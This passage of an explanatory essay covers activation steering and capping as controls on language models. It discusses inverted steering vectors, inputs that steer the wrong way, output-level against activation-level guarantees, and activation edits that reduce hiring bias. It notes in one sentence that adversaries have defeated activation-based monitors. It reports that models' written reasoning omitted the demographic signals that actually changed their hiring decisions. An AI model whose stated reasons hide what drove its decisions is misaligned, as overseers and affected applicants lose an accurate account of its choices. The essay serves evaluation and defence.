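A direction can also identify a concept very well but have the opposite of the expected effect when added to the activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in three models for all five concepts they tried. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector for wealth-seeking separated texts with and without the trait almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), but adding it made wealth-seeking answers less likely. A cap subtracts from its direction, so capping this one could make the model more wealth-seeking even while the guarantee about the component held exactly. The researchers searched for these cases among the outputs of individual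 attention heads, so their results don't show how common the problem is in the residual stream.

They propose steering with the vector and checking whether later heads that detect the concept move towards or away from it. If they move away, the operator reverses the sign. This improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, but the check classified only 81% of vectors correctly. Testing the finished control on real requests is slower but more direct, and would show the shop whether capping sycophancy reduces wrong answers on those requests.

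### Inputs that nobody tested

A vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on particular inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called these inputs "anti-steerable" and found that they made up almost half the inputs in many of the affected datasets. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), every method of building the vectors raised the average score, but 29% to 43% of samples moved in the wrong direction. These were multiple-choice tests, and many shifts may have been too small to change an answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in which vectors had weaker effects after researchers added new instructions to the prompt, as operators often do.

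An operator can screen out some bad vectors in advance, because the 2025 study found that a vector is more reliable when the differences within its contrast pairs point in similar directions. The operator can also test the finished assistant. Such tests give a statistical limit, which the proof about activations does not improve. Determined adversaries have also defeated both activation-based and other kinds of monitors and defences.

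### Two hard constraints on one task

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that customers see the correct returns period. It could show the period in a box beside the chat and use constrained decoding so that the assistant can write only "30" in the box. Or it could cap activations along the sycophancy direction and let the assistant answer freely.

| | Constraint on the output | Constraint on activations |
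|---|---|---|
| What is certain for every message | The box contains "30" | The component at layer 26 stays below the cap |
| What else the customer has to rely on | The shop's policy really is 30 days | All five premises |
| What can still go wrong | The assistant writes "90 days" in the chat | The assistant writes "90 days" in the chat |
| What the shop gives up | Free wording in the box | Some accuracy, if the cap has side effects |

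The shop could sign a promise that the box will always show 30 days. It could also deal with the remaining problem by stating in its terms that the box overrides anything in the chat. For the cap, the shop could honestly promise only something about a number inside the model, which is useful to an engineer or an auditor but not to a customer.

### Where an activation constraint adds something

Output constraints work well here because a correct answer is easy to recognise. But in hiring, each answer can look acceptable even when the pattern of answers is unfair. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions against bias worked in simple tests. But when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction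 to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, including for all 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. A filter reading one decision at a time would have found a "yes" or a "no" with a plausible reason. Removing names wasn't enough either, because the models also responded to colleges associated with Black or white students.

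Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models at every layer and token. For a direction u that separates two groups, they replaced h with

h − (h·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 3 and 1, every applicant's component becomes 2. The remaining difference in interview rates was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, even when a college was the only clue. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, which is good evidence that they generalise to new inputs. General knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Simply projecting the directions out had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

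When the edit uses one direction, it fixes the component exactly. Some bias remained even then, so the guarantee didn't fully carry over to behaviour. The researchers tested only two racial groups and two genders.

An operator should check for bias before adding such an edit, because newer models may not need it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no measurable gap in 2026. The shop can run a similar test on its applicant-ranking tool by submitting each CV twice with different names. The test needs only text and can reveal a bias that no single answer would show, but it doesn't correct individual decisions, whereas the edit acts on every one.
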